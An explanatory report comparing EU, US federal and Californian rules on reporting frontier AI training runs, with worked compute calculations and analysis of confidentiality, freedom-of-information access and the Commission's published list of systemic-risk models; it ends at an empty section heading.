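# How EU, US and Californian rules keep frontier AI training notifications confidential

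## What is a frontier training notification, and what does it mean to keep one confidential?

A frontier training notification is an AI developer's notice to a public authority that one of its models has reached, or will reach, a legal threshold. The threshold is usually an amount of computation and sometimes a level of capability. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable current models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build.

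Without a legal duty to report, governments depend on what companies choose to tell them. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, made this point about a US Commerce Department proposal for compulsory reporting. A company that has made only a voluntary commitment decides what to share and when, whereas under the proposed rule the department would have chosen the questions, and a company that failed to answer could have faced civil or criminal penalties. The legislative findings attached to SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, describe reporting as a way for government to monitor, assess and respond to models whose capabilities may threaten the public (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

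A government that collects such information has to decide who else may see it. The EU, the US federal government and California have decided this differently, and in each the answer depends on the document.

### Training runs and training compute

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the entire computation that produces those weights. The developer's software runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, passing a great deal of data through the model and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch.

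The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive body interprets the AI Act, focus on the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large run and treats the same developer's later work on the model as work on the same model. A developer that fine-tunes for another six months therefore adds to the model's total compute but does not have a second model to report.

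Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training uses. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. A developer can estimate the figure from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that peak they reach in practice. For a common type of language model the developer can also start from the design:

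C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that developers split their training text into.

In one example, the European Commission calculates that training a small model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The EU's threshold for its most capable class of models, 10^25, is about 130 times higher. Another of the Commission's examples took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 6.5 × 10^23 operations if the chips ran at half their peak speed. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

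Either way, the result is the developer's own estimate, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The total includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Its advantage is that a company has to reserve chips in advance, so it knows roughly how large a training run will be before there is a model to test.

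### What developers send

The EU has the clearest example of a training notification. The AI Act classifies the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 52* of the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for that category, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the large training run begins, so a notification can arrive before training has started.

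A notification can be very short. The European Commission asks for the compute figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. The notification gets much longer if the developer argues that its model belongs outside the category despite its size. The Commission then expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises the developer to add anything else that bears on the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, parameter count, data processing and training techniques. A rival would learn something even from a short notification, but a leak could do considerably more harm when the developer is contesting its classification, because the longer notification comes close to explaining how to build the model.

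The American proposal had a different schedule. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed collecting reports through its existing surveys of American industry. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes quarterly reports that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, large computing clusters, and the company's plans for the next six months. Reports about plans are sensitive because a competitor who learned of them could still have time to react.

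California's filings are training notifications only in a loose sense. Developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reports of critical safety incidents, and the largest developers also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These filings belong in the comparison because they raise the same question of what an authority may do with sensitive facts that a frontier developer had to hand over.

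### Notifying, publishing and keeping confidential

News reports often describe AI laws as "transparency" or "disclosure" laws, without distinguishing between three separate duties. A duty to notify requires a developer to give information to an authority. A duty to publish requires someone to make information public. A duty of confidentiality restricts what the authority may do with the information it has received.

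One developer can be subject to several such rules at once. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission about the model and to keep technical documentation ready in case the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, requests it. The developer must also give a separate set of documents to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Of these four items, only the summary is public. California has a similar split. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers there must publish their governance frameworks and transparency reports, while the law sets up a separate mechanism for reporting safety incidents.

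A rule that requires a company to report its training runs to an authority does not mean the public will learn about them. If the report is treated as confidential, that restricts what the authority can disclose, but the developer can normally still publish the same information itself, including its compute figure.

Authorities can also have a duty to publish. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The public can therefore learn that a model is in this category while the Commission keeps the developer's calculation confidential.

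### Business secrets and classified information

Most of the secrecy in these regimes protects businesses. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company that gives a secret to an authority free to publish it may struggle to argue later that it took reasonable steps, so developers care a lot about the terms on which they hand over information. The company still owns the secret and can disclose it whenever it likes.

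Classified information is information that a government restricts for national security, under separate rules. Officials decide what to classify, and they generally give access only to people with a security clearance and a reason to see the material. If a government laboratory tests a new model and finds that it gives real help with building a weapon, the government could classify the result even if the developer were willing to publish it. A compute figure, on the other hand, can be a closely guarded business secret without being classified.

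*Article 78 Confidentiality*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the EU AI Act's confidentiality article, lists trade secrets and source code as one protected interest and classified information as another. Public and national security interests are listed separately, so an authority can have security grounds for withholding an unclassified document. When police or immigration authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the article requires the technical documents to stay on their premises and allows only inspectors with the right clearance to read them. It has no such rule for a commercial developer's training notification.

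### Why a filing needs an exemption

A freedom-of-information law lets anyone request government records, usually without giving a reason. The agency must release the records unless a listed exemption applies. The US federal government, California and the EU all have such laws. A developer's report becomes a government record once an agency receives it, so without an exemption, a journalist or competitor could get it by requesting it.

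Legislators can protect a filing either through a general exemption, such as one for trade secrets, or by naming a type of record in the statute and exempting all of it. Under a general exemption, officials judge each document or passage when a request comes in, and they often release the document with the protected passages redacted. California's legislature chose to exempt named types of record in SB 53. The bill's official digest, hosted by the news organisation CalMatters, lists three exemptions from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees whom SB 53 protects as whistleblowers.

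An exemption covers only outside requests. It often leaves an agency free to release a record, and it may not limit what officials share with one another. For example, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the public has no right to request California's incident reports, but the state's Attorney General or Cal OES may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies that they consider appropriate.

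### The four audiences

To call a filing "confidential" is to leave out half the information, because the word does not specify from whom. Four audiences matter.

1. The receiving authority. This is the Commission's AI Office in the EU and Cal OES in California. Under the Commerce proposal it would have been BIS.
2. Other domestic agencies, among them legislators, security services and other regulators. For an EU filing, "domestic" means inside the Union, so a German or French regulator belongs here. For a Californian filing the federal government does.
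3. Foreign governments. Under the article that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where this is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned guarantees adequate protection.
4. The public, which includes researchers and journalists. It also includes competitors and every foreign government, since nobody can publish something to citizens alone.

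Different audiences can get different parts of the same filing. An authority might hold a full risk assessment, send another agency the two pages on cyberattacks, and publish only the name of the model.

### The international question

How governments treat their own developers' filings is the nearest evidence for how states might handle disclosure under an international agreement to cap or halt frontier training, since no such agreement is in force. An agreement might exempt some runs, perhaps for medical research or under joint supervision. The parties would then have to decide what to publish about each exempted run, including its existence, operator, compute use, safeguards and results. Publishing very little would leave outsiders unable to tell an exception from a loophole, but publishing a great deal might give useful technical detail to competitors or to states outside the agreement.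 Domestic practice is an imperfect guide because a regulator can compel a company within its jurisdiction to answer and fine it for refusing, while the parties to a treaty would be asking for information from rivals they cannot compel.

### Where each regime stands in December 2026

- European Union: in force and enforceable. The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. From that date, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports, the Commission can investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines.
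- US Commerce Department: never in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its reporting rule in September 2024 as a proposal open for comment, and never finalised it.
- California: in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect.

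## Which training runs must be reported, to whom and when?

Of the three regimes, only the EU's requires AI developers to report large training runs to an authority. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty in 2024, with a threshold ten times higher, but never finalised it. California's SB 53 uses that higher threshold to decide which companies it covers, but does not require them to report their runs.

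### The EU's two-week deadline

Article 51 of the AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the European Commission explains, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A developer that exceeds that figure must notify the Commission even if it thinks its model is not dangerous. If the developer argues for an exemption, the Commission must reject any arguments the developer has not supported well enough.

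The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that the model will meet it, which for a planned run is usually before training. They can also start during training. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, likes the early results, and decides in June to continue to 1.2 × 10^25. It must notify within two weeks of that decision, even if the total will not pass 10^25 until August.

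A very large training run can fall outside the duty to notify if the model is too specialised. In its guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. It excludes models that can do only one narrow job, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or predicting the weather, so a weather model would need no notification even at 10^26 operations. The Act's definition also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company might therefore argue that it need not notify the Commission of a purely experimental model, but this would be hard to sustain once it planned to sell the model. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such disputes.

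Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model without a notice if it learns about the model by other means. It can also designate a model using criteria other than the compute presumption, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

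### The American proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed two reporting triggers: a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, building or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching that peak would take roughly 100,000 H100s at the chip speed in the Commission's example. A cluster of that size running at half its peak would perform 10^26 operations in just over three weeks.

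A company that met either trigger would have emailed the Bureau by the next quarterly deadline: 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. The email would have covered the past quarter and anything planned for the following six months, so an April notice would have included plans up to 15 October.

This first email could have been brief, because the details came afterwards. The Bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

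- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the findings
- other matters bearing on safety, reliability or national security.

The company would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that stopped doing large runs would still have had to confirm this every quarter until it had filed seven confirmations in a row.

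The American schedule could have been slower than the EU's. If a company decides in early May to start a very large run in August, the Commission should hear by late May, while the Bureau would have heard by 15 July. If the company instead planned a run in late April and finished it in early July, the Bureau might have learned of it only after it was over. The Bureau would, however, have received far more than a compute figure and a calculation.

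The proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches, non-profit organisations, universities, and any individual in the United States. The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and it noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below 10^26. It planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold of 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

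The rule never took effect, but on 26 January 2024 the Bureau issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potentially dangerous general-purpose models. The rule's quarterly reports would have kept the survey information up to date, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025.

### California has no training notification

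California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, does not require anyone to notify the state of a training run. The closest wording is its definition of a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model, which means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The compute that the developer intends to use counts too, so a company can come under the law on the day it starts a large enough run.

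Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. It must also report to Cal OES on safety incidents and, if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, on its assessments of internal use. None of these documents has to include a compute figure, and a developer can comply fully with the law without telling the state how large its training run was or when it began.

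This makes the law harder to enforce. If a company has never published or filed anything, the state has no list of large runs to check it against and cannot easily tell whether the company is breaking the law or is below the threshold. The Legislature anticipated part of the problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered, and whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered. Changing the threshold would still take a new law.

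*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies some power to check. According to the report, how well this works will depend partly on which companies the state chooses to cover, and SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California may also go further. The Governor of California's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promised next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

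### Two worked examples

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D makes it easy to compare the thresholds. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The Commerce proposal also counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations.

Run A trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

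6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Run B trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 operations

Run A would take about 12 weeks on 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, and Run B would take about six weeks on 100,000 at the same speed. Both runs' compute totals are far enough from the thresholds that the 30% error the Commission allows would not move either across one.

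| Rule | Threshold | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| Commerce proposal (never in force) | 10^26 | No report for the run | Quarterly notice to the Bureau, then answers to its questions |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, but no notice of the run |

Run B passes all three thresholds, yet the EU is the only place where its developer has to send a training notification today.

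Later training can change the result for Run A. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original run plus any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which software rewards successful answers) or other material modification by the developer. If Run A's developer used another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model in California. In the EU, the developer would already have notified the Commission.

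The Commerce proposal was less clear. It defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its threshold applied to a "training run", and it had no rule for adding up compute across runs. So Run A's developer could have argued that neither stage passed 10^26 on its own.

### Most Claude models released in 2026 are below 10^26

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer gave an approximate figure for its Claude models in a post titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed this to better algorithms, which let a developer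 get more capability from the same compute.

Whether the figure includes reinforcement learning matters a great deal for SB 53. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from social media that it does. If so, most of these models are below California's threshold even after the later training is added. There may be exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, another user in the same discussion, guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more.

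SB 53's duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training one such model does not extend these duties to a company's smaller models, although the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving them. The whistleblower protections are broader, covering safety staff at a frontier developer who report catastrophic dangers from any of its general-purpose models.

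The Commerce proposal might have worked better, because a company with a large enough cluster would have had to notify the Bureau even if it never did a run above 10^26. The Bureau's questions would have covered the company's work on any "dual-use foundation model", a category defined by size and dangerous capabilities, with no minimum compute. A developer that rented its chips from a cloud provider might have avoided the cluster trigger, since it could have argued that it never possessed a cluster.

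Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose comments appear in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He thinks a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

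David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he compared the threshold with leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. Sacks spoke on 30 November, four days before Kaplan's post. His figure may be right for the largest models, but it is a poor guide to most of Anthropic's. The cost to small companies is a separate problem, and a revenue test like California's could spare them without raising the compute threshold.

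McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep it secret. SB 53 did not require the disclosure. The Commission should already have a much more precise figure for any of these models that Anthropic sells in the EU and trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Government and military runs

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers systems, meaning finished products, while the duty to notify concerns the models inside them, so the exclusion does not clearly apply to training runs. A defence ministry that trained a model only for its own use would probably not have to notify anyway, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that put them on the market. A company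 that sells the same model to an army and the public must still notify, because the use is not exclusively military.

The Commerce proposal had no exemption for government or military work, so a company training a model under a Pentagon contract would have been covered like any other American company. It is less clear whether the proposal would have covered a federal agency's own training run, because it would have applied to entities "organized under the laws of the United States" and gave organisations, companies and corporations as examples.

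California's SB 53 has no general exemption for military models, so a frontier model still counts as one when the military uses it. However, lawful activity of the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk, so developers need not include it in their risk summaries. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so such a contract could remove some of the developer's duties.

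A defence ministry or intelligence agency could therefore train a model larger than Run B for its own use without having to notify anyone under any of these rules. Other governments would have particular reason to worry about such runs under an international limit on training, but there is almost no experience of reporting them under the domestic rules.

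## What does the European Commission keep confidential, and what must it publish?

The European Commission must keep confidential most of what developers tell it about their training runs. The AI Act also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A separate law lets people in the EU request documents the Commission holds. But a journalist who asked for the notification of Run B, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, would probably get only parts of it.

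### Who has to keep the notification confidential

Article 78 of the Act places a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, the national authorities that check AI products, and the "notified bodies" that certify some of those products. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the duty also covers any other person or organisation involved in applying the Act. An outside expert the Commission hires to test Run B's model therefore has the same duty as an official. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably has it too. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026, though it is unclear whether it did so under the AI Act.

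The first paragraph of Article 78 names five interests that these people must protect:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, particularly inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

The list is not exhaustive, because the words "in particular" come before it. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that the duty exists because EU and national authorities need to trust one another when they cooperate.

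The protection for investigations lets the Commission withhold a document even if it contains no business secrets. For example, the Commission could withhold a plan to inspect how Run B's developer secures the model's weights, to avoid warning the developer.

The protection for trade secrets has an exception, taken from Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. That article protects people who reveal a secret while exercising freedom of expression, including press freedom, or who expose wrongdoing to protect the public interest. A journalist who published a leaked notification might use it as a defence if the developer sued, but it does not oblige the Commission to give journalists any information.

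### What the Commission may ask for, and how long it may keep it

Article 78(2) lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose.

The first limit adds little for a training notification, because Article 52 already requires only the information necessary to show that the model has met the condition. It matters more when the Commission asks follow-up questions. For example, a developer could refuse to hand over its whole training codebase if the Commission only needed to know how the developer had counted operations.

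The deletion rule sets no fixed period. The Commission has reason to keep Run B's notification for as long as it supervises the model, which could be many years. It has less reason to keep benchmark forecasts from a developer that contested its classification and lost, once any legal challenge is over. Deletion protects the developer from later leaks but also prevents anyone from obtaining the document through a later request.

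A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for favouring companies over regulators. It misreads the article as letting authorities disclose information only where this is "strictly necessary", when that test applies only to what authorities can request. Its more serious criticism is that a company can often block access just by asserting that something is confidential. EU courts do expect companies to explain the harm that disclosure would do, but a regulator with few staff may still find it easier to accept a company's claim than to dispute it.

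The rest of the article matters less for training notifications. The third paragraph deals mainly with AI systems that police, border and immigration authorities use, and requires consultation before anyone discloses certain information about them. Under the fourth, the duty of confidentiality does not stop authorities from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings. If the Commission learned from Run B's developer that the model's weights had been stolen, it could warn national cybersecurity agencies. The fifth governs exchanges of information with regulators outside the EU.

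### Model documentation and the gap in Article 52

The Act's rules on general-purpose models, reproduced in law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, include confidentiality clauses in Articles 53(7) and 55(3). Each clause applies Article 78 to any information or documentation obtained under its article, including trade secrets.

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation on each model. An annex to the Act details what this must include, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and compute used. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk and covers matters such as safety evaluations, serious incidents and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information on their behalf if they need it for their own supervision. The information remains confidential when it reaches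 them.

Article 52, which contains the duty to notify, has no such clause. A lawyer for someone seeking Run B's notification could argue that the legislature deliberately left the protection out, since it included it in two other articles. Article 78 also sits in a chapter mostly about monitoring AI products after they go on sale, whereas the notification concerns a model still in training.

This argument is unlikely to succeed, because Article 78 applies to all information that the Commission obtains while carrying out its tasks under the Act, and receiving notifications is one of those tasks. The narrower reading would also, oddly, require the Commission to protect Run B's compute figure in the technical documentation but not the same figure in the notification. The clauses in Articles 53 and 55 are better read as reminders to companies that were worried about handing over trade secrets.

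The same reasoning covers answers to the Commission's formal requests for information under Article 91, which also has no confidentiality clause of its own. The Commission can use these requests to ask for documents well beyond what Article 53 requires.

### How a journalist could ask for Run B's notification

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law, gives EU citizens and anyone living in the EU a right of access to documents that the Commission holds. Companies and organisations registered in the EU have the same right. The right covers documents that the Commission has received as well as those it has written, so the regulation applies to Run B's notification as soon as it arrives. The regulation does not apply to technical documentation that the developer is keeping in case the AI Office asks for it, because the Commission does not have it yet.

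A journalist in Lisbon can ask the Commission for the notification without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases. Because the notification came from a developer, the Commission must consult that developer unless the answer is clear. The developer can object to disclosure but cannot veto it.

If the Commission refuses, the journalist has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, and the same time limits apply to its second reply. After a second refusal, she can complain to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding, or sue in the EU's General Court. The court can annul the refusal, and the Commission then has to make a new decision.

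The Commission can refuse to release a document on several grounds. One exception covers commercial interests, including intellectual property, and another covers inspections, investigations and audits. Neither applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security has no such override, so the Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must still release any parts of a document that no exception covers.

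Article 78 requires the Commission to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001, so the regulation still applies. The Commission therefore could not reject the journalist's request just by citing Article 78 and would need to rely on one of the regulation's exceptions.

### Would releasing the compute figure harm the developer?

To withhold a document under the exception for commercial interests, the Commission normally has to explain how disclosure would specifically and actually harm those interests. The risk of harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.

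Run B's compute figure is 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The figure alone does not tell a rival how large the model is, because a small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a large one trained on less. The rival can make a guess, though. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers with a fixed amount of compute got the best results by using about 20 tokens per parameter. If D = 20 × P, the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D becomes C ≈ 120 × P². For Run B:

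P ≈ √(1.8 × 10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 1.2 × 10^12 parameters

The true figure is 1 trillion, so the guess is only about 20% too high. The guess is close because Run B happens to use 30 tokens per parameter, which is near the rule. Many developers train smaller models on far more text than the rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If the rival used the same method on the small model in the Commission's example, it would get 25 billion parameters instead of 3.8 billion.

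The developer therefore has a reasonable but not overwhelming argument that the figure is commercially valuable. Its argument is much stronger for the description of the calculation, which may include either the parameter count and the amount of training text, or the number of chips and how efficiently the developer used them.

Before the model's launch, even acknowledging that the notification exists could reveal to competitors that a very large model is coming. This concern largely disappears after launch.

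### The public interest, and files that are presumed confidential

The journalist would probably fail by arguing only in general terms that the public has an overriding interest in knowing about powerful and possibly dangerous models. In 2013 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against LPN, a Portuguese conservation group that wanted the Commission's file on a dam. The court held that general considerations were not enough to establish an overriding interest, and that the group had to show why disclosure was especially pressing in this case. The journalist would do better with a specific reason, such as evidence that the developer had notified the Commission months late.

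A case about another kind of AI suggests how a court might separate information that can stay confidential from information that must be released. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, requested documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested software meant to detect lying travellers. In 2021 the General Court annulled part of the responsible agency's refusal because the agency had withheld some information that the commercial exception did not cover. But the court let the agency withhold much of the companies' information and found no overriding public interest in releasing it. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

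The Commission can also avoid examining documents one by one, because EU courts let it presume that every document in certain kinds of file is confidential. They first accepted this in 2010 for files on state aid, meaning government subsidies to companies, and later for files on mergers, cartels and proceedings against member states for breaking EU law. The cartel ruling came in 2014, after the energy company EnBW sought the Commission's file on manufacturers that had fixed the prices of electrical equipment, hoping to claim damages from them. The Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that releasing the documents would harm the manufacturers' commercial interests and the purpose of its investigation. An applicant can still challenge the presumption for a particular document, but this is hard without having read it.

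These presumptions rest largely on the rules about who can see a case file. Cartel law gives accused companies limited access to the Commission's evidence, and those limits would mean little if anyone could get the same evidence through a freedom-of-information request. The Commission could make a similar argument about an investigation under the AI Act. If it investigated Run B's developer, it might treat the notification as part of the investigation file and refuse to release any of it.

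The argument is weaker for a notification submitted routinely, with no investigation open. It is more like the scientific reports that drug companies submit to get a medicine approved. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency decided to release most of a clinical trial report by PTC Therapeutics, and the company sued to stop it. The Court of Justice ruled against PTC in 2020. It held that the agency did not have to presume the report was confidential, and that PTC should have explained specifically how releasing each passage it wanted to protect would harm its interests. The judgment came more than four years after the agency's decision, which shows how a company can delay a release by suing.

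On this case law, the most likely results for Run B's notification are as follows. They assume that no investigation is open.

| Part of the notification | Could the journalist get it before launch? | After launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the developer and the model | Probably not | Yes |
| Date of the notification | Probably not | Probably |
| Compute figure | No | Uncertain |
| How the developer calculated it | No | No |

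The date may be the most useful thing to ask for. It has little commercial value once the model is on sale, and the journalist could compare it with the launch date to get some idea of whether the developer notified on time.

### What the public list has to include

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published, and to keep it up to date. The list is the only information from the notification process that the Commission must make public without being asked.

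The Act does not specify what each entry should contain, although it does list the required fields for its public database of high-risk AI systems. The list must at least identify the models, and it would be of little use without the developers' names. The Commission does not have to include the compute figure, the notification date or whether the developer contested the classification. It also does not have to indicate whether a model is listed because of its compute or because the Commission designated it on other grounds.

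Even a bare list would reveal something about training compute. If a model were listed because of the compute presumption, the public would know that its training took more than 10^25 operations. For most of the Claude models it released in 2026, Anthropic has already disclosed that training took fewer than 10^26 operations, so listing one of them on that basis would place its compute between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

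The duty to publish is "without prejudice" to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. This clearly allows the Commission to leave out technical details, but it is less clear whether it could leave out a whole model. Omitting a model that is already on sale would be hard to justify, because its existence is public and the listing reveals little about how it works. If the Commission could omit any model whose developer objected, the duty to publish would have little effect.

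Publishing an unreleased model's name as soon as the notification arrives could reveal an unannounced product. The simplest solution would be to delay the entry until the model launches.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, September 2026) argues that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. The European Commission similarly considers an internal model to be on the EU market if, for example, the developer's own use of it is essential to a service the developer sells there. If the Commission always waited for a public launch before listing a model, it would never list these. It could instead publish the developer's name with a neutral label such as "internal model", which would disclose that the model exists but little else.

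Deciding what counts as one model is also a problem, because the Commission groups together all of a developer's versions from the same large pre-training run. It acknowledges that outsiders may need non-public technical details to tell whether a release is a new model. Suppose a company sells three products based on one such run. If the Commission listed all three names in one entry, it would reveal their common origin, which the company might consider a trade secret. If it listed only the first, readers might wrongly conclude that the others were below the threshold.

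A model's absence from the list would not prove much either. For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because later versions count as the same model, this extra time can apply to a product released in late 2026.

### Has the Commission published the list?

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed public list. The European Commission's web page on Article 52 shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026 and links to the guidelines on general-purpose models, but not to a list. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* confirms that the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but does not name the developers or their models. Neither page gives a publication date for the list or a reason for a delay.

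This is not conclusive, since the Commission could have put a list elsewhere on its many websites. But a list that journalists and researchers cannot easily find adds little transparency. In September, the Commission also declined to comment on which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to a report by the German technology site heise that Cornelißen cites.

The European Commission has been quicker to publish lists of companies that sign voluntary codes. When it announced the start of enforcement in summer 2026, it named more than 180 organisations that had signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Signatories generally want the publicity, so publishing their names raises few concerns about trade secrets.

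### The first requests for information

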